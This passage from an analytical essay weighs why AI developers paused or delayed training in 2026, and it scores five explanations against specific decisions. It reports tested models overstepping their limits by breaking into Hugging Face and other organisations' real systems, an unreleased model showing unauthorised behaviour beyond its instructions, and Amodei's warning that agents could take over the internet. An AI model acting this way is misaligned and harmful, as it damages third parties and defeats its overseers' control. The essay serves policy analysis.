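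The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan federal bill introduced in May 2025, would go further. It would cover current and former employees and contractors of AI companies, and protect reports that a company had failed to respond properly to a specific danger, even if it had broken no law. Senator Chuck Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Unless it passes before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

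Anthropic has also sent members of Congress a draft bill that would protect whistleblowers at the largest developers. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Employees might then be protected nationwide when they report a danger, but their employers would no longer have to follow some of the state rules that now make such dangers public.

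## Why companies slowed down, or did not, in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause, OpenAI paused some of its training, and Anthropic later delayed a model. The five explanations of safety spending differ on when companies would slow down, so these events provide a rough test of them.

| Explanation | When a company should slow down | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | When its rivals slow down too, or when waiting costs it very little | A costly delay by one company alone |
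| Overconfidence | After a surprise shows its leaders that its models are more dangerous, or its safeguards weaker, than they thought | No change after such a surprise |
| Reputation | After bad publicity, and in ways that outsiders can see | A costly delay that the company keeps quiet |
| Ownership | When its owners or directors have aims besides profit and the power to act on them | Companies with very different structures behaving alike |
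| Accountability | When a court, regulator or auditor is likely to impose a cost | A costly delay with no penalty in prospect |

The test is rough because it covers only a few decisions, nearly all of them by two companies, and outsiders have not seen the discussions behind them.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, the company promised stronger safeguards for more capable models and said it would not release a model it found too risky until those safeguards were ready.

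Anthropic had loosened this policy before. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released a model under its third level of safeguards before fully defining the fourth, despite originally promising to define it first. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current one specified which capabilities would require the fourth level.

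In February 2026 the company went further and dropped its promise to pause on its own if its safety measures were inadequate. Competition explains this well. Concern for reputation explains it less well, because the summer's break-ins had not yet happened, so the company had little bad publicity to respond to, and giving up a well-known promise of caution was unlikely to protect its reputation for caution.

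In June, Anthropic argued that a pause by a single developer would only change who leads the field, Quartz (2026) reported. It said a credible slowdown would need several leading developers, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped too. Gan's model supports this argument, because when one of its three companies slows down, the other two keep racing each other.

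Some critics doubted that Anthropic wanted a slowdown on any terms. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". Money may also have mattered, since Anthropic raised $30 billion in the month it dropped the promise.

But Anthropic was holding back its Mythos model at the time, keeping it off general release from February to June. Amodei later wrote that the delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post. No rival had agreed to wait, so the delay counts against the simplest version of the competition account.

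A company usually loses less ground by delaying a release than by delaying training, because it can still use the unreleased model in its own research. Delaying a release also gives rivals less to copy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans so closely. An American company that holds back a release may therefore preserve its lead over Chinese developers, although it loses revenue.

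### The break-ins and OpenAI's pause

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. Anthropic disclosed similar incidents on 30 July, Meta on 5 August and Google on 18 September, according to KTVU. In each case, a model that the company or its contractor was testing had reached other organisations' real systems.

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of the leading developers published a statement asking the American government to help build the tools to slow AI down if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it. Pachocki has also argued that no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed, according to The Next Web.

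OpenAI then slowed down without waiting for the government or its rivals. On 18 August it said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release, while it strengthened its research systems and attacked them to find weaknesses. Its largest planned training run remained on hold, though smaller ones continued.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, gave two reasons for the pause. One was the Hugging Face break-in. The other was a set of test results on 7 August for Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released. The results were so strong that Astra might have reached the level of cyber risk that OpenAI's safety rules call "critical".

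These events fit the overconfidence account better than any others in 2026. Within about a month, OpenAI's leaders learned that their controls were weaker than they had thought and that a new model might be more dangerous. They then paused to repair the controls. Concern for reputation would explain a response to the break-in, which was public, but it explains less well why a private test result also mattered.

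Anthropic said in August that it did not need to slow down. It had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations, but Amodei later said that such incidents at Anthropic and other companies were less severe than OpenAI's. If less severe incidents were a smaller surprise, they should have produced a smaller response, so the overconfidence account can explain both companies' decisions, while the competition account explains only Anthropic's.

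The two companies' responses may have differed less than their statements suggested. Anthropic disclosed in its October filing to go public that it had suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning after its models escaped, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Meta and Google do not seem to have paused any training after their own break-ins.

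### Amodei's call for a slowdown

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued that the industry had to slow down. The first of his two reasons was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI. He wrote that this had begun to speed up progress drastically around the summer, and that it might outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

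His second reason was the Hugging Face break-in. He argued that a group of AI agents with the same faults but greater ability could cause catastrophic damage, and might be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. He wanted every developer to act as if the break-in had happened to it.

Amodei also said he had not supported a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous AI. He said current models were far better to study, so even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

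He proposed three steps:

- outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, who would check its safety practices and report incidents;
- common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries;
- coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately, but said the others needed cooperation from other companies or governments. The competition account predicts this division, because evaluators don't necessarily slow a company down, while limiting its own pace would help its rivals. Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5.

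The timing also fits other explanations. METR published its investigation of the break-in on 26 August, which gave Amodei new evidence of the danger. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had drawn public attention to the same danger, and the company was preparing to sell shares. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto noted that some readers took the essay for marketing ahead of the share sale, though he chose to take Amodei's worries at face value.

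Sam Altman agreed with the call and promised that OpenAI would accept similar evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that neither man had endorsed the whole plan. Altman's promise was an example of the "race to the top" that Amodei hopes for, though accepting evaluators does little to slow a company down. Even this measure has proved hard to carry out. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators have not received full employee-like access, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

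The governments that would have to coordinate a slowdown showed little interest. Mills (2026) reported in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that President Trump wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", while China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. Mills also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic faced pressure to keep improving their models to justify the valuations they hoped to reach when they went public.

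### OpenAI halts a launch

On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU reported that the company's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that OpenAI said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. If the report is right, staff had more influence over this launch than most public disputes suggest.

The halt probably cost OpenAI money, because a finished model can earn revenue as soon as it is released. The halt fits the overconfidence account if the tests revealed behaviour that OpenAI's leaders had not expected. But businesses would not want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so a company that cared only about sales might also have held the model back.

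Reputation and accountability could also explain the halt. The next day, OpenAI's president signed the White House Accord and the New York Times reported that staff had warned executives before the summer's escapes. An accident with a new model that week would have been especially embarrassing.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic said in a filing on 26 October that it had recently delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, before a developer teaches the model to follow instructions. The company delayed it to make its intellectual property and its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, harder to steal. According to NDTV, Anthropic warned investors in the filing that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

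On 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company would move pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Tech Trenches treats this as the delay mentioned in the October filing. They are probably the same delay, though Anthropic may have delayed training twice.

Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. Most of the first group came from teams that build and run the models. Glass.ai counted 119 safety staff, and even if that count was too low, the transfers were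 large by comparison.

ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Amodei called the six weeks "substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and their lead over Chinese models is seldom longer than six to 12 months. If "a few months" means three, a company that stopped all progress for six weeks would lose nearly half its lead over an American rival. If it led a Chinese rival by six to 12 months, it would lose 12% to 23% of that lead.

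Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. It postponed the general release of some other advanced models that had not met its standards, and limited the use of one model inside the company. But smaller research projects continued, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Amodei called the launch delays costly.

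The training delay itself may have cost far less than six weeks of progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much Amodei's measures would slow AI down:

| Measure | Who would follow it | Median effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks | Anthropic | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
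| Waiting 14 days before a new frontier model helps to build the next | Anthropic | AI that fully automates AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| Waiting 60–90 days | All frontier developers, by law | The same two milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5–5 months later |

The training delay has a small effect because research continues while the company waits. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to each new model, so the company repeatedly cannot use its best model for research. The estimates are very uncertain, and Lifland thinks the figure for the training delay is slightly too low. The estimates also may not account for taking more than 100 people off other work.

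In Gan's race model, a company that falls a month behind its two rivals loses 2.75% of its expected value, and one that falls six weeks behind loses 3.8%. By this rough estimate, a six-week setback would cost Anthropic about $57 billion if the company is worth $1.5 trillion. If the delay sets Anthropic back by only two or three days, the cost falls to roughly $3 billion. Competition would make a company very reluctant to accept a $57 billion loss alone, but many other motives could outweigh a $3 billion one.

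One of those motives comes from competition, because a thief who copied the weights could give a rival Anthropic's model without the cost of training it. Spending six weeks on better security might therefore protect more of the company's lead than the delay gives up. Mathur reported that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The part of the delay meant to improve the model's behaviour is harder to explain by competition.

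Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher and closed up 15.9%. This does not prove that investors reward care, because there were other reasons to buy. Tech Trenches noted that an important group of share indexes added Anthropic that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported rumours that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, although some experts doubted them.

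### Fourteen days alone, or ninety together

In his November essay, Amodei asked for a law barring companies from using a much more capable new model to develop its successors for the first 60 to 90 days. He said that Anthropic would try a 14-day wait itself, which is less than a quarter of the shortest wait he proposed for the law.

A company worried about competition would make the same distinction, so the gap is not necessarily hypocritical. In Gan's model, a month's delay costs a company 0.25% of its value if its rivals wait too. Waiting 14 days while rivals continue would cost 1.3%, more than the 0.7% cost of a 90-day delay for everyone. These figures assume that each day of waiting sets a company back by a day, which overstates the cost of Amodei's measure because research can continue with older models. The comparison still shows why a company might support a rule much stricter than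 its own practice.

Anthropic's 14-day wait does not cover work on safety, security or alignment once the company has cleared a model for internal use. The exemption is sensible because a stronger model may be good at finding flaws, but it makes the rule easy to weaken because Anthropic decides which work counts as safety. Tech Trenches complains that the company has not said who will check that it waits the 14 days or who will publish a record of the work. Embedded evaluators could do both if they had enough access.

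Tech Trenches also objects that outsiders cannot verify the training delay, because they never saw the original date and will not see the new one. It accepts that Anthropic probably did move the date, since a false statement in the company's filing could have legal consequences. It also argues that Anthropic's warnings about AI tend to appear close to product launches or financing events. That pattern is weak evidence of a motive, because Anthropic had so many of these events in 2026 that almost any statement would have come close to one.

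Anthropic's lobbying gives critics a better argument. The company sent members of Congress a draft bill, which became public in October. It would have let the government seek to halt a model only through a federal judge, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. In November, Amodei asked for much wider powers to block models and said that states should be free to go further in most areas. Anthropic may have listened to its critics, and one of its policy staff had already said the company would revise the part of the bill that overrode state laws. But it has not published a bill containing the new limits on speed.

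Critics who want a longer slowdown think Amodei still overrates how well companies can manage the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland replied that this would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China, because America's lead is far too short. Mowshowitz objected that Amodei gave no argument for his claim that companies can build AI safely.

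Amodei answers that a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable, and that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He agrees that voluntary measures are not enough, because one careless company could endanger the public even if the others behaved well. But if Lifland is right about the size of the problem, a company could make every sacrifice Amodei describes and still be badly overconfident.

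OpenAI published its own proposal on 30 November. Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that their company would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked other developers to make the same commitment. Altman called for limits on how intelligent such a system could become relative to people. According to Tech Trenches, the statement set no numerical limit, timetable or means of enforcement, so OpenAI gave up little by making it.

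### How well each explanation fits

The scores below are judgments about how well each explanation accounts for a decision and its timing. A strong score does not mean the explanation was the main cause.

| Decision | Competition | Overconfidence | Reputation | Ownership | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February: Anthropic drops its promise to pause | Strong | Weak | Weak | Weak | Fair |
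| August: OpenAI pauses some training | Weak | Strong | Fair | Weak | Fair |
| August: Anthropic sees no need to slow down | Strong | Fair | Fair | Weak | Weak |
| September: Amodei calls for an industry slowdown | Strong | Strong | Strong | Weak | Fair |
| September: OpenAI halts GPT-6.1 Astra | Fair | Strong | Strong | Weak | Fair |
| November: Anthropic announces its delay and 14-day wait | Fair | Fair | Strong | Fair | Fair |

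Ownership is a weak explanation because no public evidence shows that OpenAI's foundation or Anthropic's trust ordered any of these decisions. Both companies slowed down, while Meta and Google, which have no such bodies, apparently carried on. But OpenAI and Anthropic also had the strongest models, which gave them more reason to be careful whoever owned them. Anthropic had the same trust when it dropped its promise in February as when it delayed training in the autumn, so the trust alone cannot explain the change. The founders' new votes may have made the November announcement safer for them.

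California sued OpenAI on 16 November, three months after OpenAI's pause and three weeks after Anthropic's filing disclosed a training delay. The lawsuit therefore caused neither decision. The prospect of a lawsuit might have contributed, since OpenAI knew by July that its models had broken into another company, and the European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. Accountability is more clearly connected to Anthropic's disclosure, because the company reported the delay to investors in a legal document a month before Amodei wrote about it.

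More than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November, Nolan reported, soon after a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety published its critical statement. If the October and November delays were the same, neither the protest nor the statement can have caused the delay, although both may have affected how Amodei presented it. The break-ins and Coxon's resignation came early enough to have influenced the decision to delay.

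The explanations for a slowdown are hard to tell apart because one accident can at once change leaders' beliefs, damage a company's reputation and make lawsuits more likely. Anthropic warned in its filing that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring reputational damage and sweeping regulation to the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A company that slows down after a rival's accident may therefore have learned something about its own models, or may only be preparing for the backlash.

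Anthropic's decision in January could be more informative. If a rival releases a much stronger model first and Anthropic still extends its delay, competition will not explain its behaviour well. If pretraining starts on time, outsiders will need the embedded evaluators to tell them whether the safeguards were ready.
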